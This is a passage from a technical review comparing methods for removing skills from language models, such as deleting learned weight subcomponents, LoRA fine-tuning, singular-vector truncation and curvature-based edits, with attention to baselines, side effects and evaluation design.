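- Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, compared methods at the point where the model kept 95% of its original score on a measure of general usefulness. They also measured the area under the whole curve, because two curves can cross and a single limit then favours whichever method happens to be ahead there.

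The limit should be fixed before anyone sees the results. Kaleem did this and found that gradient difference never met the requirements on either of two models. On one of them, gradient difference reduced recall of the unwanted facts to chance only when perplexity had risen by a factor of 1.40. When NPO also missed the limit on that model, Kaleem relaxed the limit to 1.35 in a further run and separately reported the models selected under it.

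### The ceiling on cross-entropy

A model with no information about a text gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of 1/V, so its cross-entropy is ln V. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so uniform probabilities would give it a cross-entropy of 10.83 nats, about 8.1 above its score on ordinary text.

An edit can push cross-entropy past the ceiling of ln V by making the model confidently wrong. Kaleem taught GPT-2-small the birth cities of invented people and then used several procedures to make it forget some of them. A version that had never learned those facts gave the correct city a log-probability of −9.0 nats on average. The versions that had unlearned them averaged between −28 and −46. Not knowing where someone was born wouldn't cause a model to rule out the right city, so the lower values don't mean that more knowledge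 is gone. A fair comparison therefore counts any cross-entropy above ln V as ln V. Otherwise an edit that makes the model avoid the right answer would score better than one that removes the knowledge.

Most edits should not raise the loss even as far as the ceiling of 10.83 nats. A model that had never read German could still learn from other languages that spaces and full stops are common, so its loss on German text would be below the ceiling. An edit that reaches the ceiling has probably removed some of that general knowledge too, at least in German contexts.

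### Matching size, data and tuning

The size of an edit is hard to match across methods. Deleting a neuron in Bushnaq and colleagues' model changes 1,536 weights, 768 in each of two matrices. Subtracting one subcomponent can change every weight in a matrix, which may be millions, though a few thousand numbers can describe the change. *SCALPEL* allows each method to alter ten components. Guo and colleagues gave most of their methods the same number of weights to train and, in a separate test, compared edits that set the same number of weights to zero.

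Two edits of equal size can differ in their side effects. When Kum and colleagues deleted coding weights chosen from the top 0.5% in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, cross-entropy on Wikipedia text rose by 0.61 nats. A random deletion of the same size raised it by 0.13. This control shows that size doesn't explain the effect on coding, but a random deletion that did as much general damage might have hurt coding more than the targeted deletion did. Someone choosing a practical tool should therefore compare edits with equal side effects and let their size vary. A test of whether particular parts are special needs one control matched on size and another matched on side effects.

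Matching the data means counting the data used to find the components as well as the data used for the final edit. Each of Bushnaq and colleagues' labels can draw on about 1,200 tokens of text, in excerpts of up to 41 tokens. If an editor picks a subcomponent because its label mentions German, much of that text was probably German, and the component edit had this advantage over LoRA in the German-language experiment on this model. Whether the advantage is unfair depends on how many edits are made, because everything that went into the decomposition counts toward a single edit but can be divided among a hundred.

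Merullo and colleagues compared three methods that require very different data. Splitting a matrix into singular vectors requires none, while their curvature method used about 20 million tokens of general text. Training a mask to switch off individual weights required examples of the memorised passages to be removed. The researchers also used such examples to choose which layers to edit with the curvature method, though not to split the weights.

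The data used to score an edit should be separate from the data used to make it. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that some benchmarks for image-and-text models test forgetting on the same images used for unlearning. A model can fail on those images and still recognise the same landmark in a new photograph. Similarly, fine-tuning on a handful of German sentences could suppress those sentences but leave the model able to use the rest of the language.

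Tuning alone can decide which method wins. Chew and colleagues compared two fine-tuning methods, RMU and KL Min. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on target data towards a random direction, while KL Min raises the loss on target data and penalises KL divergence on retained data. RMU won clearly at a learning rate of 0.00001, where KL Min seemed to do nothing, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 0.00005. Because a shared learning rate can favour either method, each needs its own search, with a similar number of attempts.

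Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. Wang and colleagues found that careful tuning greatly improved older methods based on gradient ascent, and that some of these could then outperform newer methods. Chew and colleagues searched for good settings for nine methods, and plain gradient difference then came first on one model and second on the other.

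Whether the skill came from the original training or from later fine-tuning also matters. In Chew and colleagues' experiments, facts added by fine-tuning mostly disappeared within one pass through the unlearning data, while facts from the original training faded much more slowly. Restoring the old weights undoes fine-tuning completely, so at least one edit can remove a fine-tuned skill without side effects. For a skill learned in the original training, there is no such earlier version of the network to restore. A method that does well on planted facts or backdoors may therefore do worse on a skill like German.

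### Seeds and retained data

A random baseline needs several draws. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that deleting five random attention heads lowered a model's score on maths problems by 6.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8, so a single draw could have suggested either no effect or a substantial one. Fine-tuning results also vary between runs. When Kaleem applied NPO to GPT-2-small with three random seeds, only two of the runs met the limit on side effects.

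Learned components add another source of variation because the decomposition starts from random values. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent from one run with the most similar one from another. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, where 1 means that two subcomponents are the same apart from their size. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.01, so the runs have something in common, but a subcomponent that removes a skill cleanly in one decomposition may have no close counterpart in the next. Testing the method rather than one lucky subcomponent would therefore take several decompositions.

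Finally, the retained data must be broad enough to reveal the damage. If they contain only English, an edit that destroys every language except English looks as precise as one that removes only German. They should include text close to the target, where damage is most likely, as well as general text. Guo and colleagues tested facts similar to the ones they edited and also gave the model an exam covering many subjects. Vigouroux and Sharkey measured side effects on more than 100,000 tokens of general text, leaving out sequences that contained their target prompts.

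Adding more evaluation text doesn't help if averaging hides the damage. If one retained token in a thousand is Dutch, and removing German also raises cross-entropy on Dutch by 5 nats, the average rises by only 0.005 nats, far below a limit of 0.1. Scoring Dutch separately would reveal the damage.

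## What happens when learned components are deleted from a language model?

Researchers have deleted trained subcomponents from three small language models: the four-layer model described earlier, a twelve-layer model trained on the same collection of text, and GPT-2-small. The deletions mostly weakened the intended behaviour and changed little else. Nobody tried deleting a few neurons or singular vectors on the same tasks, so it is unknown whether that would have worked just as well.

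Bushnaq and colleagues used deletion to check the role of the subcomponent, mentioned earlier, that helps each token attend to the previous one. It is part of a query matrix, which helps determine how much each token attends to earlier tokens. They deleted the matrix's subcomponents one at a time, and attention to recent tokens fell sharply only when they deleted this one.

The other query subcomponents serve as a control, but they are poorly matched to the tested one, which is the largest in its matrix and is active at nearly every position. Deleting it would probably have had the biggest effect whatever its function. The test also measured attention, not the model's predictions, so it provides little evidence about removing a skill.

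### Deleting pieces of CSS

Vigouroux and Sharkey chose writing CSS, a skill that a user might recognise. Their target data were CSS files from the Pile, with comments removed because they would have brought in the mechanisms for plain English. The decomposition needed about 7% of the computation of the full one, partly because it had room for far fewer subcomponents (about 6,600) and trained for an eighth as many steps. It ended with 1,638 subcomponents in use, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition.

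The first test was to keep these 1,638 subcomponents and delete everything else. The KL divergence between this reduced model and the original was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested, including English. If the original model is certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.6 means that the reduced model gives that token a probability of 55%, while a divergence of 2 means 14%. The reduced model tended to predict "the" on English text and "count" on Python.

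The 1,638 subcomponents are therefore roughly sufficient for CSS, but deleting them all would remove much else along with CSS, because many of them are also active on other text. For example, a model has to keep track of brackets and line breaks in any programming language, and learning this separately for CSS would have no benefit.

Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore made a shortlist of subcomponents that are often active on CSS but rarely on general text, and inspected it by hand. They describe three in detail. One, in the first layer, seems to predict the hyphen after a keyword, as in "font-size". Another, in the last layer, seems to predict units such as "px" or "%" after a number. The third, also in the last layer, is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

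Subtracting any one of the three subcomponents from the intact model made its output worse on CSS and left it almost unchanged on other languages. To see where else a subcomponent mattered, the edited model was run on 100 random samples, and the five in which the subcomponent was active most often were examined. The hyphen subcomponent was active in some HTML and Python files, but only where they contained CSS snippets.

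The small side effects are partly due to how the shortlist was made, since a part that is rarely active on general text shouldn't affect it much. The damage to CSS is more informative, because training never includes a test of what happens when an active part is missing from the intact model. But each deletion removes only a fragment of the skill, such as writing a unit after a number. Vigouroux and Sharkey don't report the effect of deleting the whole shortlist at once, so it is unclear how much of the model's CSS ability one could remove before its HTML or JavaScript got worse, which a trade-off curve would show.

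### Deleting "np" and "pd"

The cleanest removal so far involves two much smaller skills, completing "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey removed them from the twelve-layer model, which has 85 million weights outside its token tables, about three times as many as the four-layer model. The decomposition produced 248 subcomponents.

They deleted each of the 248 subcomponents separately and measured how much the output changed on the two prompts. Some deletions affected only "np", some only "pd", and some both. Every subcomponent was relevant to at least one prompt, because the method leaves mechanisms that are irrelevant to both in the residual component.

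The four-layer model had shown a similar division when it was decomposed for both prompts together and then for each prompt alone. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 18 had a close match only in the "numpy" decomposition and 19 only in the "pandas" one. Another 32 seemed to serve both prompts, and the remaining eight had no close match in either.

Some subcomponents that serve both prompts also have general functions on other text, so Vigouroux and Sharkey deleted only those specific to one prompt. This completely suppressed the chosen completion, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. For a choice between two tokens, lowering the likelier token's probability from 0.9 to 0.85 gives a divergence of about 0.01.

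This result is more convincing than the one for CSS for two reasons. First, the prompts differ by a single word, so using one as retained data for the other is a strict test. A subcomponent counted as specific to "np" only if deleting it left "pd" unaffected. Second, the selection was based on the two prompts rather than on how rarely a subcomponent was active in general text, so it does not explain why the side effects on general text were small, although training had still pushed towards small effects.

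The test of removal was narrow, however. Vigouroux and Sharkey measured removal on the same two prompts they had used to find the subcomponents, and they excluded any text containing those prompts when they checked for side effects. Neither test covers "import numpy as" in the middle of a long program. If other lines of that program already use "np", the edited model might copy it from them. Vigouroux and Sharkey did try the prompts in ordinary code after a different edit, which swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents.

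### The comparison with a target-only decomposition

Vigouroux and Sharkey's only baseline was a decomposition of the twelve-layer model trained on the two prompts alone, without a residual component. Its subcomponents correctly reproduced the model's output on the prompts, but deleting any single one had heavy side effects on general text.

The damage comes from input directions for which the target data don't determine the weights. Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed a toy network with five inputs, using data in which only the second input was switched on. In the first matrix, the target-only method got the weights for that input right but filled in arbitrary values for the other four. The targeted method found a single subcomponent in each matrix. In the first and last matrices, this subcomponent was similar to the one that a full decomposition finds for the second input.

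Both methods produce rank-one parts and train them to reproduce the same two completions, so the difference in side effects must come from the general text and the residual component that goes with it. The result shows that reproducing the skill does not guarantee that a set of rank-one parts can be deleted cleanly.

However, the target-only decomposition is probably easier to beat than the simple baselines. Its subcomponents can contain large arbitrary parts that cancel only when all the subcomponents are present. Singular vectors are perpendicular, so they can't cancel one another. Neurons are parts of the original network and contain no weights created to fit two prompts. Either baseline might still do badly at removing "np", for instance because the same neuron serves several skills, but the target-only method's failure isn't evidence of that.

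### Two facts about athletes in GPT-2-small

Christensen and Smith had earlier obtained seemingly clean deletions from a decomposition trained on target data alone. Of the 96 subcomponents active on their two sentences about athletes, three in the first feed-forward layer each responded to only one part of an athlete's name. One was active only on the "obe" in "Kobe", one only on "Bryant", and one only on "Woods".

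Suppressing these directions in the original model made it much less likely to name the right sport. For Kobe Bryant, the effect was greatest when the researchers suppressed the directions for both his first and last names. They suggest that "Kobe" alone is enough to indicate basketball, whereas "Tiger" usually isn't a name.

Christensen and Smith's edit removed the model's association from the athlete to the sport, but not the one from the sport to the athlete. When they asked the edited model for the most famous athlete in golf, it still answered "Tiger Woods". Removing the fact entirely would require finding and removing that second association too.

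Why did these edits seem clean, when Vigouroux and Sharkey found that every target-only subcomponent caused heavy damage? One likely reason is that Christensen and Smith didn't subtract the subcomponent itself. They scaled its write direction u and its read direction v to length 1 and replaced the matrix W with

W − (uᵀWv)uvᵀ

The number uᵀWv measures how much of the pattern uvᵀ the original matrix W contains. The edit removes that amount, regardless of how large the subcomponent became during training.

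In the earlier example, the part's read direction is (1, 100) instead of (1, 0), so subtracting the part changes the output on the unrelated input (0, 1) by 100 times the write direction. The edit that Christensen and Smith used would change that output by only about 0.01 times the write direction. But it would also leave 99.99% of the mechanism's output on (1, 0) in place, so the model would keep the skill. With this kind of edit, a badly wrong read direction tends to leave the skill in place rather than damage unrelated outputs. Since the edits did lower the probability of the right sport, the directions were probably not that far off.

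Christensen and Smith checked their edits for side effects on 100 short factual sentences written by GPT-5, such as "The Mona Lisa was painted by Leonardo da Vinci", while Vigouroux and Sharkey used a large sample of general text. Damage to code, dialogue or another language could easily go unnoticed in a test that uses only short factual sentences. Christensen and Smith call their evaluation qualitative and task-specific.

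They also tried a cruder deletion, setting the output of one feed-forward layer to zero. Causal tracing, a method that corrupts the input and then restores one part of the network at a time, had suggested that the fact about Bryant could be edited in any of the first six feed-forward layers. Yet the model could still name basketball without the layer that seemed best for editing. Deleting the first feed-forward layer did eliminate the answer, but only because it broke the whole model. Suppressing one or two directions in that layer was far more selective. However, deleting a whole layer is a weak baseline, and deleting a few of the layer's neurons would have been a fairer test.

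### The comparisons nobody made

None of these papers compares deleting subcomponents with deleting neurons, singular vectors or matched random parts, or with fine-tuning the skill away. Christensen and Smith did use singular vectors as a baseline, but only in a toy model with two attention layers, and they tested how few parts could reproduce the model's output, not which parts remove a skill most cleanly.

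The missing comparisons matter most for "np" and "pd", where the results look best. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe these completions as a relatively easy target because they are short memorised sequences that each depend on a specific token, so other methods would probably do well on them too. A LoRA trained to stop predicting "np" after "import numpy as", with a penalty for changing anything else, might also have very small side effects. The word "numpy" is also so distinctive that a handful of neurons might respond to little else. A divergence below 0.01 is impressive in absolute terms, but without these baselines one can't tell how much of that result is due to the decomposition.

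Vigouroux and Sharkey expect that removing broader knowledge would take more care, both in choosing the target data and in designing the edit. The subcomponents capture only what the model uses on the chosen examples. Two prompts are enough to fully specify the skill of completing "np", but a short list of sentences can't cover everything a model knows about biology. The models are also tiny by current standards, and even the twelve-layer one is only about the size of GPT-2-small. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that larger models may bring problems they haven't foreseen.

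## Does editing components beat fine-tuning?

On the four-layer model, editing subcomponents beat fine-tuning when there were very few examples of the skill, but the advantage shrank or disappeared as the number of examples grew. Two experiments compared the methods directly. One manually rewrote how the model handled emoticons, and the other destroyed its ability to handle German.

### Rewriting emoticons by hand

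Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that "o" would follow ":" instead of, say, ")". Colons are also common in ordinary text, so the edit must take effect only where the model treats the colon as the start of an emoticon. They found six subcomponents in one feed-forward matrix that are active almost exclusively on the first character of an emoticon. In one of these, they kept the read direction and replaced the write direction with one that makes "o" more likely.

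The baseline was a set of LoRAs trained on the same matrix. Each example was the start of an emoticon with the 20 tokens on either side of it. Training rewarded predicting "o" at the right place and penalised KL divergence on the other tokens. With 947 examples, the LoRAs had a better trade-off than the hand edit, in text around emoticons and in text generally. With ten examples, they were still better around emoticons but worse in text generally. Ten examples contain only about 400 tokens, too few to represent everything the edit should leave unchanged.

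The task suited the hand edit, and Bushnaq and colleagues call it cherry-picked because they chose it after noticing that the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. But they used the first editing technique they tried, and they suspect that a better write direction would disturb the following layer less. The LoRAs also depended on the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent's importance scores to find the training examples. They think component edits are most promising where labelled examples are hard to get.

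### Removing German by training one number

Lucius Bushnaq, the first author of that work, published the German experiment on the forum LessWrong on 25 June 2026. The aim was to destroy the model's German, apparently its strongest language after English, while preserving its English. The edit trained only the scales of existing subcomponents. These scales work like the masks used in the decomposition, except that they can also go above 1 or below 0, and a negative scale reverses the subcomponent's output. Training can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse existing subcomponents, but it can't add new ones.

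The LoRAs had the same objective as the component edits, which was to raise cross-entropy on German to 10.83 nats, the ceiling for this vocabulary. The objective also penalized changes to the model's predictions on English. The German training text came from the proceedings of the European Parliament and ranged from 2 to 2,048 tokens, while English text was unlimited. Bushnaq tuned the learning rate separately for each method and each amount of German, and ran every setting nine times with different German text. The limit on English damage was about 0.1 nats, measured on English from the Pile.

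| What was trained | Numbers trained | German tokens needed | French and Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of one subcomponent | 1 | About 4 | Almost untouched |
| Rank-1 LoRA on the same matrix | 1,536 | Between 4 and 32 | Heavily damaged |
| Rank-1 LoRA on all 24 matrices | About 55,000 | 32 | Heavily damaged |
| Rank-4 LoRA on all 24 matrices | About 221,000 | 32 | Damaged, but less |

The rank-1 LoRA on the same matrix is the most informative baseline because it could have learned exactly the same edit. Changing a subcomponent's scale from 1 to m adds the rank-1 matrix (m − 1)uvᵀ to the original matrix. The LoRA instead learned an edit that needed more German and damaged other languages, so the component edit did better because it was more restricted. Both methods edited the same matrix, so the read and write directions from the decomposition must have contributed something.

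In the best runs the scale became negative, so the edit inverted the subcomponent instead of deleting it. In other runs the scale became very large, which also ruined German but worked less well. Bushnaq suggests that suppressing German where it occurs does less collateral damage than amplifying one part until the model breaks. The size of the change may also matter. If English text contains even a trace of the read direction, side effects grow with the scale's distance from 1, which is 4 for a scale of −3 and 19 for a scale of 20.

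The 10.83-nat target favours inversion over deletion, because a model that had merely lost its German should have a lower loss. Reaching the target probably requires making some wrong tokens more likely, which an inverted subcomponent can do. An average loss of 10.83 nats also doesn't imply uniform guessing, because a model that scores 2.7 nats on half of the tokens and 19 on the other half would have about the same average. Bushnaq did not test a scale fixed at 0, so the experiment doesn't show how well plain deletion would have worked. It also doesn't show whether the model's German is recoverable after inversion.

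### Choosing a subcomponent by its label

Before trying the single-scale edit, Bushnaq ranked the subcomponents by a numerical score and trained the scales of the top 16. With little German text, this earlier edit damaged English less than the rank-1 LoRAs on all 24 matrices did. As the amount of German text grew, the LoRAs matched it and eventually did less damage.

The 16-scale edit also damaged the model's performance in other languages because of a mistake in the set-up. Bushnaq wanted to preserve everything except German but told the AI agent running the experiment to preserve English, so the retained data contained no French, Spanish or Italian. With 2,048 German tokens, both the 16 scales and the LoRAs often did severe damage to all three languages. Neither harmed performance on computer code, although the training text contained none. The LoRAs also sometimes did serious damage to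 English from the Pile while doing well on the parliamentary English they were trained on.

The labels may explain why the 16 scales did so much damage. Thirteen of the 16 subcomponents had labels about foreign or non-English text in general, and another had a label that mentioned German together with Swedish and Finnish. Only the sixth on the list had a label for German alone. Because the training data contained only German and English, a subcomponent for foreign text in general would have looked as useful as one for German.

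Training only the sixth subcomponent gave the result in the table. The model kept its French and Spanish but not its Italian. Bushnaq suspected that the label was incomplete, and a further look at the text on which the subcomponent is active confirmed that it isn't purely German. The label had led to a better edit, but no one relying on it alone would have expected the damage to Italian.

This is encouraging for selection by label, but it isn't a clean comparison with selection by score, because the two edits also differed in the number of subcomponents and the label-based choice came from a shortlist that the score had produced. A better control would have been to train each of the other 15 scales alone. If several had also removed German while sparing French, the result would be weaker evidence for selection by label. Bushnaq also made the switch after seeing the damage to other languages,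 so the results for French and Spanish are not an independent test of the choice. However, the labels left only one candidate, so there was little room to pick one that did well by chance.

### The German text already used

The four-token figure leaves out the German text used for the decomposition and the labels. Bushnaq acknowledges this, calling the comparison "cheating" in a sense. The label alone could be based on about 1,200 tokens of excerpts, roughly 40 times as many as the LoRAs needed. The decomposition probably used far more. Even if each of its 400,000 training steps used only 512 tokens and one token in a thousand was German, the total would be about 200,000 German tokens.

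Needing 28 fewer tokens has no practical value for German, since more German text is easy to find. It could matter for a behaviour with only a handful of available examples, such as a rare failure, but only if the decomposition had already isolated a subcomponent for it. The decomposition's training data would have to include the behaviour often enough for it to learn that subcomponent, even if nobody had labelled the examples.

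The extra German text doesn't explain the difference in side effects. The LoRAs still damaged French and Spanish when they were trained with 2,048 German tokens, more than the label could have been based on. Their retained data was parliamentary English, with no French or Spanish, whereas the decomposition used the much more varied Pile. A fairer baseline would add general text from the Pile to the LoRAs' retained data. The LoRAs might then spare French and Spanish too, since they would be penalized directly for changing those languages. Bushnaq's result is more relevant to cases where the person editing the model has forgotten to protect something, because the component edit did less damage to languages it wasn't designed to preserve.

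### Would sparse autoencoders do as well?

One commenter on the experiment asked whether a sparse autoencoder would have given the same result. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large collection. It is also trained on a lot of text before use, and researchers can label its features in the same way. If it did as well, the result would be weaker evidence for parameter decomposition in particular. The commenter expected parameter decomposition to do better but wanted to know by how much.

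Bushnaq replied that the test would not be easy because the closest equivalent edit was unclear. A feature is a single direction in the activations, whereas a subcomponent has two. One could fix one side of a rank-one LoRA to a feature's direction, but training the other side would still involve far more numbers than training a single scale. One could also add a fixed anti-German direction to the activations (a steering vector), but it would be present even when the text contained no German.

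Directional ablation avoids both problems. It removes only the part of the activations that lies along a feature's direction, so it has little effect where that part is small. If d is the direction scaled to length 1, the activations x become x − d(d·x). Applied at the input of a matrix W, this has the same effect as subtracting the rank-one matrix (Wd)dᵀ from W. Multiplying that rank-one matrix by a trainable strength would give an edit with one trained number, which is fairly close to the German edit.

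Directional ablation has already given selective results on larger models. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) used 100 sentences in each language to look for language-specific features in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. It kept the features that were active on every sentence in a language, then discarded those that were also active on all 100 sequences of random tokens. This usually left fewer than five features per language. Removing the top two German features in a layer raised cross-entropy on German and hardly affected the other languages. The method failed on English, possibly because the model's general concepts are entangled with its English.

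Removing one language can still harm related ones. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, removed French features from a Gemma model with about 2 billion weights. This harmed the model's French most, barely affected its Japanese, and noticeably harmed its Spanish in some layers. In six layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. The German subcomponent may similarly affect Italian because the two languages share a part.

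A selective rise in cross-entropy doesn't guarantee that a model has lost the ability to do tasks in a language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that suppressing language-specific features in a Llama model with about a billion weights changed perplexity but did not reliably affect accuracy on XWinograd, a multilingual reasoning test. The German experiment measured only cross-entropy, and its model is too weak for most such tasks.

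Given these results, a sparse autoencoder could plausibly also produce a selective German edit on the four-layer model. The results don't show which method is better, because they come from different models and don't compare the methods at the same limit on side effects.

### Fine-tuning against noise

*SCALPEL* reports a much clearer win, but for fine-tuning. Its rank-two LoRA makes right and wrong answers equally likely while leaving the model's behaviour on general text unchanged. The baselines were eight localisation methods, which score parts of the model by their importance to a task. They included causal tracing and a mutual-information score, which estimates how much a layer's activations reveal about the answer. These methods only identify parts, so the researchers turned each one into an edit by corrupting its ten highest-scoring parts with noise.

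The table below gives results for four of the eight baselines on translation and on indirect object identification (IOI), which tests whether a model can tell who receives something. For example, if Eve and Frank arrive and Eve passes the letter to someone, the right answer is "Frank".

| Edit | Translation: accuracy lost | Translation: perplexity | IOI: accuracy lost | IOI: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
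| None | 0 points | 11.1 | 0 points | 11.1 |
| Difference in mean activations + noise | 15 points | 13.1 | 18 points | 210 |
| Attribution patching + noise | 10 points | 12.5 | 30 points | 19.7 |
| Causal tracing + noise | 10 points | 14.1 | 38 points | 104 |
| Mutual information + noise | 18 points | 12.3 | 30 points | 68.4 |
| *SCALPEL* | 20 points | 11.2 | 43 points | 11.2 |

On translation, the LoRA removed barely more of the skill than the best baseline. The test set had at most 40 questions, so the gap between 18 and 20 points is about one answer. The difference in side effects was also moderate, since a rise in perplexity from 11.1 to 12.3 is about 0.1 nats of cross-entropy. On IOI, however, the noise badly damaged the model. Causal tracing came closest to the LoRA in accuracy lost, but its edit raised cross-entropy by 2.2 nats and cut the average score on 24 other tasks from 0.50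 to 0.04, compared with 0.49 for the LoRA.

Noise is a weak baseline because it can't separate skills that share part of the network. In the earlier example of a matrix with two skills, the target input (1, −0.75) and the retained input (0, 1.25) both have length 1.25, so adding random noise of the same typical size to all four weights would disturb both outputs equally, on average. Even if a localisation method identifies exactly the right matrix, adding noise to the whole matrix loses that advantage. Deleting a neuron or singular vector at least leaves the rest of the matrix intact.

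The baselines also had far less opportunity to avoid side effects. *SCALPEL* tuned every method's settings to balance removal against general ability, but trained only the LoRA's weights to preserve behaviour on general text. The result shows that a trained edit beats untargeted corruption, but not that the LoRA would beat a careful deletion of subcomponents, or that the parts chosen by importance score were the wrong ones.

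The LoRA sometimes pushed the model towards wrong answers, as the inverted German subcomponent had, rather than just making it unsure. In one IOI example, it changed a 31-point preference for the right name into a 22-point preference for the wrong one.

Component edits face a strong competitor when examples are plentiful. Each *SCALPEL* skill had about 160 to 320 training examples, far more than the handful of tokens with which the single German scale did best. *SCALPEL* also reduced common-sense accuracy by 10 to 38 points in six models with between 1 and 9 billion weights, while raising perplexity by at most 0.25. Nobody has tested edits to learned subcomponents on models of that size, so their advantage over LoRA has so far been shown only in a 67-million-weight model with very little target data.

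## Does a weight decomposition beat plain singular vectors?

In the main comparison on language models, a weight decomposition beat singular vectors in a small model and roughly tied with them in a larger one. Merullo and colleagues tried to stop both models from reciting memorised text. They split the weights according to the curvature of the loss, deleted the parts with the lowest curvature, and compared the result with deleting the parts with small singular values. The curvature parts are calculated algebraically, whereas subcomponents are found through trial deletions.

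### Ranking parts by curvature

Moving the weights in a direction of high curvature (a sharp direction) immediately damages predictions, while moving them equally far in a flat direction has little effect. Recording the full curvature of a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns would take a table with 2.4 million rows and as many columns. Merullo and colleagues approximate it with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two much smaller tables, A and G.

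Let x be the activations that enter the matrix W, and let g be the gradient at its output, which measures how much the loss changes when each output number changes slightly. Let A and G be the averages of xxᵀ and ggᵀ over many tokens. The eigenvectors vⱼ of A are perpendicular input directions, and each eigenvalue μⱼ is the average squared size of the activations along vⱼ. The eigenvectors uᵢ of G are perpendicular output directions, and each eigenvalue λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to output changes along uᵢ.

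Each pair of directions uᵢ and vⱼ gives a rank-one matrix uᵢvⱼᵀ. Its coefficient in W is Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ, and summing Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ over all pairs gives W exactly.

Adding a small amount ε of a part to W changes the output by ε(vⱼ·x)uᵢ, so the loss changes by about ε(uᵢ·g)(vⱼ·x). The part's curvature is the average of (uᵢ·g)²(vⱼ·x)² over all tokens, provided that the gradients are computed with next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. K-FAC treats the two factors as independent, so it approximates this average by the product of their separate averages, λᵢμⱼ.

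The edit ranks all parts by λᵢμⱼ, keeps the largest until their products reach a set share of the total, and deletes the rest. Suppose the λ values are 3 and 1 and the μ values are 4 and 1. The four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which sum to 20. With a 60% share, the edit keeps only the first part, and with a 75% share it keeps the first two.

Singular-vector truncation keeps the larger singular parts and deletes the smaller ones. Singular values depend only on W, so truncation keeps a large part even if its read direction never occurs in real text. Curvature ranking depends on the text but does not use Cᵢⱼ, so it can delete a large part of W if that part lies in a flat direction. The directions it ranks also come from activations and gradients rather than W, so they can in principle separate skills that singular vectors mix, such as those in the earlier two-skill matrix.

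### Why memorised text looks flat on average

Deleting the flattest parts to remove memorised text is consistent with earlier research that linked memorised examples to sharp curvature, because flatness here is an average across many texts. A small weight change in the wrong direction can make a model lose a passage it has stored word for word, but that direction differs from passage to passage. Suppose one text in 1,000 has a curvature of 100 along its own direction, and the other 999 have none there. The average curvature in that direction is 0.1. A direction that every text uses, with a curvature of only 1 on each, has an average of 1 and ranks higher.

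Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested this explanation on small networks, where they could compute each layer's curvature without K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorise. When they kept only the 45 or so sharpest directions in the first layer, the classifier did almost as well as before on photographs but gave the trained label for fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cut-off could separate the two kinds.

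The data used to measure curvature also mattered. A second classifier was trained on photographs of which 10% had wrong labels. In one late layer, the sharpest directions separated correctly and wrongly labelled photographs well, but only when Bernstein and colleagues measured curvature on the correctly labelled ones alone. Getting the cleanest split therefore requires already knowing which examples the network should not have learned.

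### Recitation in two language models

Merullo and colleagues edited two OLMo-2 models. The models' training text is public, so the researchers could search it for passages that the models recite. For the 7-billion-weight model (7B), they collected 1,000 passages in which the model, given 64 tokens, reproduced the next 48 exactly. They tuned the edits on half of the passages and tested them on the other half. In a second test, the model had to supply the last eight tokens of each of 512 historical quotations.

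They also compared both edits with a strong competitor, BalancedSubnet, from *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024). BalancedSubnet trains a mask that switches off individual weights to raise the loss on memorised passages while keeping it low on other text. In the original experiments, other unlearning methods struggled to remove as much memorised text while preserving the model's general performance. For this comparison, Merullo and colleagues trained the mask on the passages they had set aside for tuning.

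| Model | Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B | Low-curvature parts deleted | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B | Small singular parts deleted | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 7B | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B | Low-curvature parts deleted | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
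| 1B | Small singular parts deleted | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| 1B | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |

In the 7B model, curvature and singular vectors did about equally well. Singular vectors were ahead by two of the 500 test passages and curvature by about seven of the 512 quotations, but gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The model also had slightly lower perplexity after the singular-vector edit. When near-exact recitation was counted too, curvature had a larger lead on the quotations. The model still recited 23.8% of them after the curvature edit and 30.4% after the singular-vector edit. On the training passages, singular vectors did better by this measure, with 6.8% still recited compared with 8.8% for curvature.

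The 1B result is clearer. Curvature was ahead by 12 percentage points on the quotations, a difference of nearly 80 quotations, and its perplexity was also slightly lower.

BalancedSubnet reduced recitation of new passages from the same collection, but the model could still recite most of the quotations. The other two methods are better for someone who wants a model that recites nothing, though someone who wants to remove particular copyrighted passages might prefer to keep the quotations. The paper is inconsistent about this. The main text treats less recitation of the quotations as better, while an appendix describes the quotations as a check that the edits preserve knowledge they weren't meant to remove.

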